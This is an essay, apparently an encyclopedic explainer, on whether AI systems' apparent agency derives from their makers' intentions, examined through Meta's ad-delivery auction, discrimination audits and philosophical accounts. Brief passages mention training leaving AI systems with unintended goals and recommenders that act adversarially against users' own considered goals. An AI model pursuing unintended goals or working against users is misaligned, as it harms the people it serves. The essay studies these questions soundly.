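# Whether the apparent agency of AI systems is parasitic on the intentions of their designers and owners

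## The argument and the terms it uses

Agency, in philosophy, is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. People have it, and most philosophers think many animals do too, but hardly anyone thinks a stone does. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are harder to place. Engineers routinely call them "agents", and some appear to pursue goals, but people built them all for their own reasons. One view is that whatever agency these systems seem to have really belongs to the people who design and own them.

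Targeted advertising is a useful test case because the commercial motive is so plain. A targeted advertising system is software that uses data about a person to pick the advertisement most likely to get a click or a sale. It changes what it shows when people stop responding, no employee chooses the individual advertisements, and it is natural to describe it as trying to get clicks. Yet it would not exist if a company had not expected to make money from it. From there a short argument leads to the conclusion that the trying is only apparent:

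1. The system has its purpose only because its builders and owners want profit.
2. A purpose that a thing has only because some other agent intends it to have that purpose is a derived purpose.
3. An agent needs original purposes, meaning purposes that do not depend on another agent's intentions.
4. So the system is not an agent, and talk of what it wants or tries to do is a metaphor for patterns of causes that people arranged.

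This derivative-agency argument is a reconstruction. Several writers hold parts of it, but none of those discussed below states it in exactly this form.

Laying the argument out in steps exposes two gaps. Step 1 has to cover every purpose the system has, because a system that had somehow picked up a purpose nobody intended could still count as an agent on the strength of it, even if its builders had given it another. Step 4 draws two conclusions, that the system is not an agent and that calling it one is a metaphor, but the premises support only the first. A false description need not be a metaphor, since someone who calls a whale a fish is just mistaken. The second conclusion needs the further premise that whatever is true in "the system wants clicks" can be restated as a fact about what people set up. Talbott (2016), in *Of Machines, Organisms, and Agency*, gives roughly this account of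 machines, in which builders configure causal relations to suit their purposes and the machine's performance follows from that arrangement unless something outside interferes. The website AI Myths applies the matching paraphrase to headlines such as one announcing that AI can now design cities, which it thinks should report that people can use an AI system to design them.

### Writers who come close

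*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) defends nearly the whole argument. Rehak holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. In his view, AI systems fall short because their "intentions" come from outside and they behave deterministically, apart from randomness that developers deliberately add. When a deployed system fails to serve its purpose, manufacturers and operators modify it, which Rehak takes as further evidence that it is a tool. He also worries that calling the software an agent draws attention away from the companies and authorities that deploy it for their own ends.

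Most of that list does not concern where purposes come from. If AI systems had no internal representations, as Rehak holds, they would fail his test no matter who had set their goals. The claim about representations is also doubtful. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, point out that the layered networks behind language models can hold higher-order patterns that function somewhat like categories. Only Rehak's remark about externally set intentions belongs to the derivative-agency argument, and he gives little separate defence of it.

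Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, reach a similar verdict by comparing AI with a bacterium. The bacterium keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive, whereas machine-learning systems, they argue, work within objectives that people programmed in advance, so their goal-directedness is "more apparent than real". Their argument also combines two separate complaints, that the objectives come from outside and that the systems adapt too rigidly. Better engineering could make the systems less rigid without changing where their objectives come from. The three philosophers leave room for future systems with a limited kind of moral agency, which suggests that they don't see having a maker as a permanent bar.

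Chai and Railton accept the main factual claim in step 1 as a description of present AI systems. People mostly specify the goals of these systems (a passenger gives the destination, an engineer gives the coding task), and the system is left to form sub-goals and carry out plans. But they deny that having goals set from outside is part of the general idea of agency, since animals and people revise their final goals as well as their plans.

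Definitions do not settle step 3 either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, collect seven influential ones from computer science. In Wooldridge's (1999), agents act autonomously "in order to meet their design objectives", while in Franklin and Graesser's (1997), an agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". Step 3 fits Franklin and Graesser's definition but is incompatible with Wooldridge's.

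The same split turns up in *AI & Agency*, a set of short essays by Newman, Birhane and colleagues (2019). The information scientist Osonde Osoba defines an agent as an entity that can change its world in pursuit of "private (personal) goals". Gabriel Lima grants that programmers set an AI system's goals to suit their own needs, but argues that if an agent is a goal-oriented entity, the system is still an agent. Osoba appears to support step 3 only in part, because he adds that his notion of agency is not about independence and that some outside manipulation of agents is normal. It seems, then, that a goal can be private in his sense even if it came from somebody else.

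### Three strengths of agency

Part of the trouble is that "agent" can express claims of very different strength.

Minimal agency is the weakest kind of agency. Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, takes the definition from Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), who require that a system be distinct from its environment, act by itself in that environment, and do so according to a goal or norm. The system does not need mental representations, so a bacterium swimming towards nutrients qualifies. The three conditions do not specify whose goal it must be. Popa traces the goals of AI systems back to the people who design them, but still allows that such systems have agency in some sense.

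A stronger notion of agency is goal-directed action on beliefs and desires. On the standard philosophical theory, behaviour counts as action when the agent's own inner states cause it in the right way. Popa's example is a person who takes coffee from the cupboard because she wants a cup and believes there is some there. Whether the advertising system has this kind of agency would depend on whether it contains something that functions as a belief, such as an estimate that a person will click, and something that functions as a desire. The origin of these states doesn't matter on this theory, so the coffee drinker still acts even if her desire owes much to an advertisement.

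Morally responsible agency requires much more. Formosa and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is conscious and acts with a purpose, but nobody thinks it deserves moral blame. On the standard view they describe, a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and grasp moral requirements, and both abilities require consciousness.

I suspect much of the pull of the derivative-agency argument comes from this last notion.

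The bear shows that a thing can lack moral responsibility and still be an agent in both weaker senses. So although it would be absurd to blame the software and excuse the company, it doesn't follow that the software does nothing at all, even if that inference is easy to make. To establish anything people don't already accept, a defender of step 4 has to deny that the advertising system has minimal agency, or at least that it acts on states that work like beliefs and desires.

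### Agency in degrees

The three strengths are still too coarse for comparing machines. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) replaces the single scale with five dimensions, so one system can have more agency than another in some respects and less in others.

| Dimension | What it comes to | Who has at least a little of it, according to Dung |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in varied situations and holding on to them when disturbed | All living things; chess engines |
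| Autonomy | Starting one's own activity; relying on learning | All animals; game-playing learning systems |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's mediation | All animals; goal-directed robots |
| Planning | Having learned that some outcomes are worth reaching for what they lead to | Intelligent animals such as scrub jays; reinforcement-learning systems |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons, with beliefs and the ability to reflect on them | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals |

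A system must have some goal-directedness to be an agent. Following Dennett's intentional stance, Dung counts a system as minimally goal-directed if treating it as having goals helps to predict or explain its behaviour. A pocket calculator does not qualify, because there is no state it keeps seeking out. A more demanding form of goal-directedness requires the system to represent how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and to use both in choosing what to do.

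Dung discusses the designer's role under autonomy. Dung reasons that if a system's dispositions are mostly built in, its designer still controls much of its behaviour. The system is more autonomous the more it learns and the more it develops goals that its designer did not intentionally give it. Dependence on a designer is therefore a matter of degree, whereas step 3 treats it as all or nothing. An advertising system would have an uneven profile. It pursues clicks or sales across very different users and learns much of how to do so from data, but it acts only on what appears on a screen, and there is no obvious reason to think that it reflects on its reasons.

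Dung calls his account origin-neutral, meaning that goals count whether they come from natural selection, human design or some other source. This weakens step 3 less than it might seem to, because he assumes from the start that artificial agents are conceptually possible, arguing that a theory that excluded them could not describe the differences between them. A defender of step 3 can accept that assumption and still insist that an artificial agent would need purposes of its own. But the defender then has to explain what is missing from Dung's fairly detailed description of agency, which never raises the question of whose purposes an agent serves.

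Chai and Railton, working with a similar list of seven capacities, compare a sponge larva with a robotic vacuum cleaner. The larva swims towards light and looks for a place to anchor on a reef, while the vacuum cleaner learns the layout of a room and switches itself on when dust builds up. They see little reason to deny that either has some claim to agency, as long as people keep its limits in view. A grain of sand carried by a current might follow the same path as the larva, but nothing in the grain is organised towards reaching a destination.

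### Four ways of depending on a maker

Saying that an AI system depends on its makers can mean several different things:

- It depends on them for existing: without them it would never have come about.
- It depends on them for continuing to run: without their upkeep it would stop or go wrong.
- It depends on them for what counts as success: their intentions fix when it is working and when it is failing.
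- It depends on them for being describable as an agent at all: leave them out, and there is no sense in saying that it pursues anything.

A thermostat depends on people in some of these ways but not in others. *What am I for?* (Taylor, 2020) uses it as an example of a thing whose purpose comes from an external agent, its designer, whereas an organism's purpose is intrinsic to it. The thermostat owes its existence to a manufacturer, but if the manufacturer went bankrupt it would keep running for years on the household's electricity. Its standard of success comes from more than one person, since the designer made it to hold a temperature and the householder chose 19 degrees. If an electrician wired it backwards, so that the heating came on in a hot room, it would still obey the laws of physics and would be faulty only relative to what somebody wanted. Yet a stranger who found it running in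 an empty house could open a window, watch the heating come on, and work out that it holds the room at 19 degrees, without considering the designer. If holding a state against disturbance is enough for a very thin sort of agency, the thermostat can be described as having that agency without reference to its maker.

A guide dog has a derived purpose, but unlike the thermostat it also has purposes that no trainer gave it. Breeders may have planned its birth, trainers decide what counts as good guiding, and its owner feeds it and pays the vet, so it needs more upkeep than the thermostat. But a dog that fails the training course still wants its dinner, chases balls and shies away from loud noises, and anyone watching could see that it is an agent without having heard of the training school. Rehak lists sniffer dogs alongside cement and differential equations as things that organisations have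 put to use. He argues that AI raises much the same questions as those did when organisations took them up, and he may well be right. But dogs are agents and cement is not, so an AI system's usefulness to an organisation cannot settle which of the two it resembles.

It is fair to reply that the dog has other purposes and the advertising system does not, and this difference shows which kind of dependence matters. The system exists only because somebody wanted profit, but the dog also depends on others for its existence. Rehak's observation that operators keep correcting their systems concerns how the systems depend on others to keep running. Only dependence on others for what counts as success makes a purpose derived in the sense of step 2. Getting from there to step 4 requires step 3, the claim that a thing whose every standard of success comes from others is not really pursuing anything.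 The thermostat and the dog neither prove nor refute that claim.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, take the last kind of dependence further. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is never a property of an individual but emerges from social interactions, and that a thing's status as an agent can vary with the observer and with the legal or technical setting. Like Rehak, they worry that talk of "agentic" models can shift blame away from corporations and developers. If they are right, an AI system's agency depends on other people, but so does everyone's, which makes it harder to draw the contrast between the machine and its makers that the derivative-agency argument relies on.

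Objections to the argument apply to different steps. Step 1 is open to question because advertising systems may serve the purposes of people besides their builders, and because there is evidence that training can leave a system with goals nobody intended. Theories of how artefacts get their purposes bear on step 2. One reply to step 3 is that evolution and upbringing gave people their purposes too, and another is that employees and companies serve other people's ends and are still agents. Philosophers who tie goals to the self-maintenance of living things defend a claim similar to step 3 on other grounds. The part of step 4 about metaphor depends on what it takes for talk of goals to be literally true.

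## How a targeted advertising system works and whose purposes it serves

Facebook's advertising platform is among the best documented, mostly thanks to researchers and regulators who suspected it of discrimination. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, leaves the setup of an advertisement largely to people. An advertiser writes the text, picks an image, specifies which users may see it, sets a budget and chooses an objective such as views, clicks or sales. Software then handles delivery, selecting which of those users see the advertisement.

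### From the bid to the click

Whenever a user's page has a free slot, the platform holds an auction among the advertisements aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking. The quality score rates the ad's text and image. Advertisers usually don't choose even the "advertiser's bid" themselves. They set a budget, and Meta's software bids for each user on their behalf without reporting the individual bids.

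Suppose two advertisements compete for one slot, ignoring the quality score. Advertisement A has a bid of $2.00 per click, and the software predicts a 1% chance that the user will click on it, so it is worth 2.0 cents per showing. Advertisement B has a bid of only $0.50 but a predicted click rate of 5%, so it is worth 2.5 cents. The platform shows B and records whether the user clicks.

Suppose that, over the following days, similar users click on A more often than the software had predicted. After retraining, the software predicts a 1.5% chance of a click on A. A is now worth 3.0 cents and wins the slot, although no one has changed the bids, the formula or any other instruction, and no employee has looked at either advertisement. The two advertisements tie when A's predicted rate is 1.25%, so an error of a quarter of a percentage point can decide which one the user sees.

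*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) lists some of the ways real auctions were more complicated at the time. Platforms avoided showing a user the same advertiser's material repeatedly, and tried to spread a budget across the whole campaign. It also reports that platforms kept a history of how different users responded to different advertisements, and used it to steer later ones towards people likely to be interested and others like them.

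In the simplest version of this design, retraining adjusts the predictor so that its estimates fit the recorded clicks more closely. This rewards accuracy rather than clicks, so a correct prediction that nobody will click is as much a success as a correct prediction that many people will. The pursuit of clicks comes from the auction rule, which uses the predictions to favour advertisements with a high expected value. So if anything here is trying to get clicks, it is the predictor and the auction working together, rather than the predictor alone, which is the part that learns.

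### Whose purposes are involved

Step 1 of the derivative-agency argument mentions one purpose, the profit of the builders and owners. Several more are involved when B appears on the screen:

- The platform's owner wants profit, next year as well as today.
- The advertiser wants sales, or suitable applicants if it is advertising a job.
- The engineers want to improve a target metric, such as revenue per thousand showings.
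- The user came to the site for something else, perhaps to see a friend's photographs.
- The software has an objective function, the numerical quantity that its training or programming increases or reduces. For the predictor, this is the gap between predicted and recorded clicks.

A system can easily serve one of these purposes while failing another. An exaggerated headline can attract many clicks from people who buy nothing, so the predictor may be accurate and the engineers' metric may rise while the advertiser wastes money. Showing more advertisements on the page might increase this quarter's revenue but drive users away by next year. Ali and colleagues see a built-in tension between providing a useful service to users and advertisers, delivering advertisements fairly, and earning revenue for the platform, because some groups of users are worth more to advertisers than others.

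Step 1 is therefore false if taken literally. A shoe shop that had no part in building the platform uses it to sell shoes, so the platform serves the shop's purpose as well as Meta's. But the defender can easily repair the step by saying that the system has its purposes only because some people want something from it. The definition allows a derived purpose to come from any other agent, and from any number of them. The objective function fits the repaired version too. Engineers choose to reduce prediction error because they expect that to help with things people care about, even though hardly anyone cares about prediction error for its own sake.

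A purpose that nobody wanted would be much harder to accommodate. The way Facebook delivered job advertisements looks like a possible example.

### Who saw the job advertisements

Ali and colleagues studied delivery by spending over $8,500 on hundreds of their own advertisements, which Facebook showed millions of times. For the employment test they advertised eleven kinds of work, including nursing, taxi driving and developing artificial intelligence. The advertisement for each job had five versions, which pictured a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or a scene with nobody in it. All ran for the same 24 hours with the same bidding strategy and target audience. Since the advertisements faced the same competition from other advertisers, a large difference in who saw them had to come from how the platform handled their content.

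Facebook reported the sex of the people reached but not their race, so the team used location as a stand-in. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to build an audience of about 900,000 white voters from one set of regions and nearly as many Black voters from another. The region where an ad was shown then indicated the viewer's probable race.

Together, the five advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while those for janitors reached one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, an advertisement for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and one for taxi drivers reached an audience that was 75% Black.

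The figures for sex are more reliable than those for race. In a separate test, Ali and colleagues ran each housing advertisement twice with the regions swapped, so that local differences in demand would not be mistaken for racial ones. They did not do this for the job advertisements, so regional differences in the appeal of certain jobs may account for part of the racial pattern. They also warn against generalising from their own advertisements to all advertisements for the same work.

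The imbalance can't have arisen only because men clicked more on the lumber jobs and the software responded to their clicks. In the team's tests with bodybuilding and cosmetics advertisements, the imbalance was there from the start of the run, before users had had much chance to respond. When the team swapped the two images after more than six hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked.

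One test used pictures that people could not see. The team took five images likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made them almost completely transparent, so that users saw a white square. When these advertisements could go to anyone in the United States, the audiences were about 60% male for the "masculine" images and about 45% male for the "feminine" ones, much like the audiences for the visible originals. Users could not have been reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software was very probably classifying the pictures and predicting who would be interested.

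The market also affected who saw the advertisements. When the team ran one advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the audience went from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. They attribute this to women costing more to reach, so that a cheap campaign loses more of the auctions for them. The pattern depends on the bids of many advertisers, and it is hard to see how any one of them could have intended it.

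### The slower loop

Each auction ends almost at once, but people revise the system over months and years. They test new versions against the old one on different groups of users, keep whichever does better on the metrics they care about, change the objective, and retire features that lose money or cause trouble. A version that predicts clicks accurately is still unlikely to last if the company earns less with it. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* makes the related point that video recommenders pursue their objective well enough to stay deployed.

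The history of Facebook's job and housing advertisements shows this loop, with much of the pressure coming from outside the company. To settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped letting advertisers of housing, jobs and credit target people by age, gender or postal code. This could not remove the skew in the 2019 experiments, which arose when Facebook delivered the ads, even though the advertiser had targeted everyone equally. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to change how it delivered ads.

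The result was the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which according to *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) Meta deployed for housing advertisements in 2023 and later for jobs and credit. It compares two shares for each demographic group. One is the group's share of the showings of this advertisement. The other is its share of all the advertisements that eligible users saw in the previous 30 days. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences:

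variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women, and the advertisement goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. An advertisement for a lumber job that went 90% to men would have a variance of 0.4 with the same eligible audience. The settlement requires a gender variance of no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 showings.

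When the variance is too high, the VRS raises or lowers the bid by a multiplier. In the earlier example, a multiplier of 1.3 would raise A's bid from $2.00 to $2.60 and its value from 2.0 to 2.6 cents, enough to beat B without any change in the predicted click rate. The module that chooses the direction uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance figure to predict which adjustment will reduce the variance. It does not receive the viewer's race or gender. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if this approach succeeds, the effect is the same as using the demographic variables directly.

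Imana and colleagues tested the VRS from outside by running the same advertisements with and without it. The VRS reduced the variance, but the adjusted versions reached fewer different people, at a higher cost to the advertiser per person. They also found that the settlement's measure counts showings rather than people, so a company could improve its score by showing the same advertisement to the same women repeatedly. Presumably the Department of Justice wanted more people to hear about housing, but it got software that reduces a measured variance. Similarly, an advertising system can increase clicks without increasing sales.

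*Into the Unknown* (2026) describes the VRS as still operating for all three categories of advertisement, though only on Meta's own platforms. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in a case about job advertisements that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to stop it from reinforcing gender stereotypes, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025). That October, France's rights watchdog also ruled against Meta over job advertisements, finding indirect sex discrimination. Meta rejected that ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

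The VRS fits poorly with step 1 as originally worded, since Meta's delivery system reduced demographic variance because a government pressed for it, not because the system's owners expected to profit. The repaired version of step 1 still holds, because the government's intentions count as much as anyone's.

### Did anyone intend the pattern?

The researchers who paid for the lumber advertisements did not intend them to go mainly to men, as they had asked for the same audience every time. There is also no sign that an engineer wrote a rule about lumber jobs. *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm*, by Global Witness, a campaign group that brought complaints in Europe, includes a reply from Meta saying that it did not allow advertisers to target job advertisements by gender. Facebook openly intended to show advertisements to the people most likely to respond, and the skew seems to have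 followed from that.

After researchers published the pattern, it was harder to call it a surprise. The Dutch ruling did not require that anyone had wanted the result. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira, reports the institute held that Meta had a duty to investigate stereotyping in its algorithm and take measures to neutralise it. A company can fail in that duty through neglect. What it then owes those affected is a question of liability, whereas step 1 depends on whether the system had acquired a purpose that nobody gave it.

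The delivery system probably had no demographic goal. We should expect a system with a goal to keep pursuing it when circumstances change, which is roughly Dung's condition. If women began clicking on lumber jobs as often as men, delivery would presumably shift towards women after retraining, and nothing in the basic auction would push it back towards 90% men. The image-swapping test also suggests this, since changing the picture turned a mostly male audience into a mostly female one. Throughout, the software matched advertisements to the people it predicted would respond, as Meta intended. The VRS, by contrast, does push back when a demographic ratio drifts, so if either system has a demographic goal, it is the VRS.

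Showing lumber jobs to men could also be described as a sub-goal of getting clicks, of the kind that Chai and Railton say AI systems form for themselves. No person chose that method, and the advertisers might have objected if they had known about it. On this description, the system played a larger part in what happened than "people arranged it" implies. But the system would drop the method if it stopped producing clicks, so the sub-goal still depends on a goal that people chose.

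The experiments therefore show that ad delivery can have effects, and probably methods, that nobody intended, but they don't show that it has a final goal nobody intended. Showing that would require evidence that a system keeps pursuing something even when this no longer serves the objective it was built for. Experiments on other AI systems provide better evidence of this.

### How much of an agent is it?

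Crook scores a system much like this one, a neural network that picks videos for users of a platform like YouTube, on eight dimensions of agency. The network is trained with reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, in this case the time users spend watching.

| Dimension | Crook's score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High | Training shapes all its actions towards one measurable objective |
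| Structural coherence | High | Its parts learn together, so they work closely together |
| Learning | Fairly high | It models complex preferences, but needs far more data than animals do and can't transfer what it learns to other tasks |
| Flexibility | Moderate to high | It adapts to each user and a changing stock of videos, but can't add new kinds of action |
| Autonomy | Low to moderate | It chooses without supervision, but only when a user prompts it |
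| Temporal coherence | Low to moderate | It can plan a series of recommendations, but has no lasting memory |
| Reflexivity | Very low | It has no machinery for examining its own goals |
| Embodiment | Very low | It has no body to move or maintain |

Crook intends these as rough estimates. An advertising system would probably score lower in two places, because the auction in the example involves less planning, considering only one showing at a time, and because the predictor, the bidding software and the auction are separate components that may not have learned together. The overall profile would still be similar, since the system strongly pursues measurable results and has almost no capacity to reflect on them.

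The eight dimensions do not include a goal's origin, though Crook notes that the objective engineers write down may differ from the one they had in mind. The profile also allows for conflict with users. Crook defines a system as adversarial to a person if it behaves as though it were maximising a measure whose value depends on the person acting against their own considered goals. An example would be a recommender that gains watch time from someone who meant to go to bed an hour earlier. A system can meet this definition even if nobody designed it to harm the user. Whether such a system manipulates people is a separate question.

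Crook scores only the software, but Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo, in *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, count users as part of the agent too. They call this combination a social machine, in which people and technical parts interact through a tightly structured interface and together do something none of them could do alone. On this view, the people scrolling through Facebook are components of its advertising system, because their clicks supply the information it runs on. They don't have to know they are taking part, and no individual user can control the result.

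Cristianini and colleagues call an agent autonomous if its own internal states determine its choices, in a way that depends on its interactions with its surroundings. They call it goal-driven if those choices also do better than chance at bringing about some outcome. Not every social machine meets both conditions. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service through which customers pay people to do small online tasks, the customer specifies the work and the workers follow instructions, so the customer controls the whole arrangement. YouTube's recommender meets both conditions, since no planner decides which videos it should show.

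A system's goals can differ from those of its participants. In the ESP game, an online guessing game, two strangers see the same picture and score points if they type the same word. The players want points, while the system collects accurate labels for its pictures. The conflict is sharper on eBay, where each buyer wants to pay as little as possible and to hide how much they would be willing to pay, but the auction works towards finding whoever will pay the most. The same could be said of Facebook, where a user looking for news of a friend helps to train a system that sells advertising.

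Cristianini and colleagues hold that a designer who sets an agent's goal does not necessarily reduce its autonomy, because the agent still chooses its own actions. They compare the agent to an eel, which migrates to the Sargasso Sea like every other eel but has to find its own way there. On their account, the advertising system could be an agent even if its purpose came entirely from Meta, which contradicts step 3.

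A defender of step 3 might reply that the standard is too low. It is certainly low, since a thermostat and an automatic door both meet the test for autonomy. It also leaves the system's goal unclear, because Facebook's delivery system did better than chance both at getting clicks and at showing lumber jobs to men. Cristianini and colleagues draw on the management theorist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. Without some limit, the maxim would turn every regular side effect into a purpose. They limit it by asking whether the behaviour has the net effect of pursuing a goal, but then we need a way to tell pursuit from mere regularity. The most promising way seems to be to look at what the system restores after a disturbance, and by that test the skew towards men was not a purpose.

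The claim that nobody outside the machine is in charge also holds better for a single auction than for the slower loop. Managers don't choose which advertisement each user sees, but they can change the objective or switch the system off. Their control is limited, though. Cristianini and colleagues imagine YouTube's executives trying to keep outrageous videos off the site. The executives would have to find rules or incentives that lead millions of participants to behave differently, which is still largely an open technical problem.

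Cristianini and colleagues take Beer's maxim to imply that the purpose of an autonomous system can't be derived from its designer's intention. If that is right, the derivative-agency argument has a problem before step 3. Meta's plans would explain why the advertising system exists and why it has its objective function, but they would not settle what its purpose is.

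## How an artefact gets a purpose from its makers

Beer's maxim takes no account of what a system's makers wanted. Popa holds almost the opposite view, that AI systems pursue goals but the goals belong to the people behind them. Hers is probably the most careful defence of the premises of the derivative-agency argument, although she doesn't accept its conclusion.

### Whose goals the system pursues

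Popa begins with autonomy, which engineers often treat as a condition of agency because a robot under remote control has little agency. Engineers use the word "autonomy" in two senses. In the weaker sense, a machine is autonomous if it runs without anyone intervening, as a chatbot does when it picks its replies from a fixed list. In the stronger sense, it pursues goals in varying conditions and perhaps sets some goals itself. Popa thinks only the stronger sense raises the question of agency.

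If autonomy means pursuing goals, we can ask whose goals they are. Popa points out that the engineering literature leaves this open. She answers that they come from the research programme behind the system, in which people designed the system to help solve a problem.

Popa's main example is a program that monitors a patient's mental health. It learns which of the patient's inputs are warning signs, without a complete list from the programmers, and advises the patient to seek help when it detects them. When the signs are ambiguous, it errs towards overestimating the risk of self-harm. Popa argues that the workings of the software alone can't explain this caution, which makes sense because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help.

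Some invented numbers show how far this is right. Suppose the designers treat a missed crisis as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If p is the estimated chance of a crisis, the program should give a warning whenever

20 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means whenever p is above 1/21, or just under 5%. Anyone who could read the code could explain each warning from that threshold, without knowing anything about the designers. But the code would not explain why a missed crisis counts for 20 rather than 2. For that we would have to ask the designers, and perhaps the psychiatrists who advised them. So the software's workings do explain what it does, and Popa is right only about the further question of why it works that way.

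Popa allows that a system can set goals of its own, but she classes them as sub-goals. The monitoring program might find that one patient ignores helplines but will ring a friend, and start suggesting that instead. It would still serve the designers' goal of getting the patient to seek help. Popa relies on a 2019 review by Ezenkwu and Starkey for evidence that systems do not go further. The review found that most approaches then available could not identify their own goals. It is old for this field, though Chai and Railton describe AI systems similarly in much more recent work. Neither source shows that every goal a trained system acquires must be a sub-goal of something its designers wanted.

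Popa also considers artificial organisms that can reproduce. She counts survival and reproduction as an animal's goals, even if the animal can't represent them. But scientists might give artificial organisms the ability to reproduce because that uses fewer resources than building each generation from scratch. In that case, she would explain the offspring and their behaviour by the overall goals of the research project. This explanation works well for the first generation but less well for the hundredth, especially if the project has closed and the organisms have escaped into a river, since by then they exist because their parents reproduced.

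Popa still grants AI systems minimal agency, since that doesn't require a system's goal to be its own. In her view, pursuing one's own goals distinguishes more advanced agents, such as adult humans. She also thinks it would be a mistake to treat AI systems simply as tools. A hammer's shape makes its purpose fairly obvious, whereas the route from a learning system's design to its behaviour is long and partly unintelligible, so we need to know its goals to make sense of what it does.

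Popa therefore supports something close to steps 1 and 2 of the derivative-agency argument, but limits step 3 to advanced agency and rejects step 4. To derive step 4 from her premises, a defender would have to show that even minimal agency requires original purposes, and she gives no reason to think it does.

Her claim that the goals "belong" to people is also less secure than her claim that people set them. If the company behind the monitoring program closed and everyone who worked on it lost interest in mental health, the program could still run on a patient's phone and advise her to seek help when the estimate passed 5%. Its designers gave it that goal, but they would no longer have it themselves. We could say that the program would then be pursuing a goal that belongs to nobody, or to the patient if she shares it. It seems at least as natural to say that the program has a goal it got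 from its designers.

### Leaving the designer out of the description

Popa developed her view partly against a definition of agency that mentions neither goals nor makers. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders 2004) defines an agent as something that is interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Whether something meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to consider.

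Floridi and Sanders illustrate the idea with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie made out of matchboxes. Each of about 300 positions has its own box, which holds coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads drawn in that game. Otherwise the operator puts each bead back, adding one more of the same colour after a draw and three more after a win. Bad moves gradually disappear from the boxes, and after enough games Menace stops losing.

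Someone who watches a single game sees no learning, so at that level Menace is not adaptable. Over a whole tournament an observer sees its play improve, and at that level it meets all three criteria. But an observer who can look inside the boxes sees that every change in its play follows from a fixed rule about beads. At this level, according to Floridi and Sanders, Menace is not adaptable and so not an agent. This last verdict is hard to accept, because if neuroscientists found the fixed rules by which brains learn, the same reasoning would seem to imply that people are not agents when we describe them in enough detail.

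Johnson argues in *Computer systems* that a level of abstraction is irrelevant to whether computers are moral agents if it separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it. She gives the example of a landmine that kills a child many years after a war. Nobody was operating the mine when it exploded, and neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child. But their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded when the child stepped on it.

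Johnson then imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them, and learns the best way into each kind of machine. After a while, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. She thinks the learning makes no difference, because people programmed the way it learns. If they can't foresee the results, they are taking a risk and should be careful about what they release.

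Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, maintain that computer systems are always "tethered" to human beings, however we describe those systems. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, contrast the user's view of an artificial agent with the designer's view, which includes the table that controls its behaviour. They argue that if the agent can't modify the table, it is not a moral agent, and its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. They also argue that the designer keeps a strong moral responsibility even if the agent can rewrite the whole table. An advertising system is a mixture by this classification, because training changes the numbers inside its click predictor but the auction rule stays the same until an engineer changes it.

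Much of this dispute is about moral agency and blame, where the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Floridi and Sanders explicitly distinguish being a source of good or evil from being responsible for it. A program could meet their three criteria while its designer remained responsible for everything it did. Popa concludes from the criticism only that their account of agency is incomplete.

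Floridi and Sanders's account is incomplete, as a small change to Menace shows. Suppose a careless operator reverses the rule, adding beads after a defeat and removing them after a win. Menace will now learn to lose, but it is as interactive, autonomous and adaptable as before, so the three criteria can't distinguish it from a machine that learns to win. Floridi and Sanders can answer that an observer could add goal-directed behaviour to the list and machines would still qualify. But from the results alone, the observer couldn't tell whether the losing machine was faulty or somebody wanted an easy opponent for a child. The observer would have to know what the machine is for, and philosophers disagree about what gives a thing a purpose.

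### Theories of function

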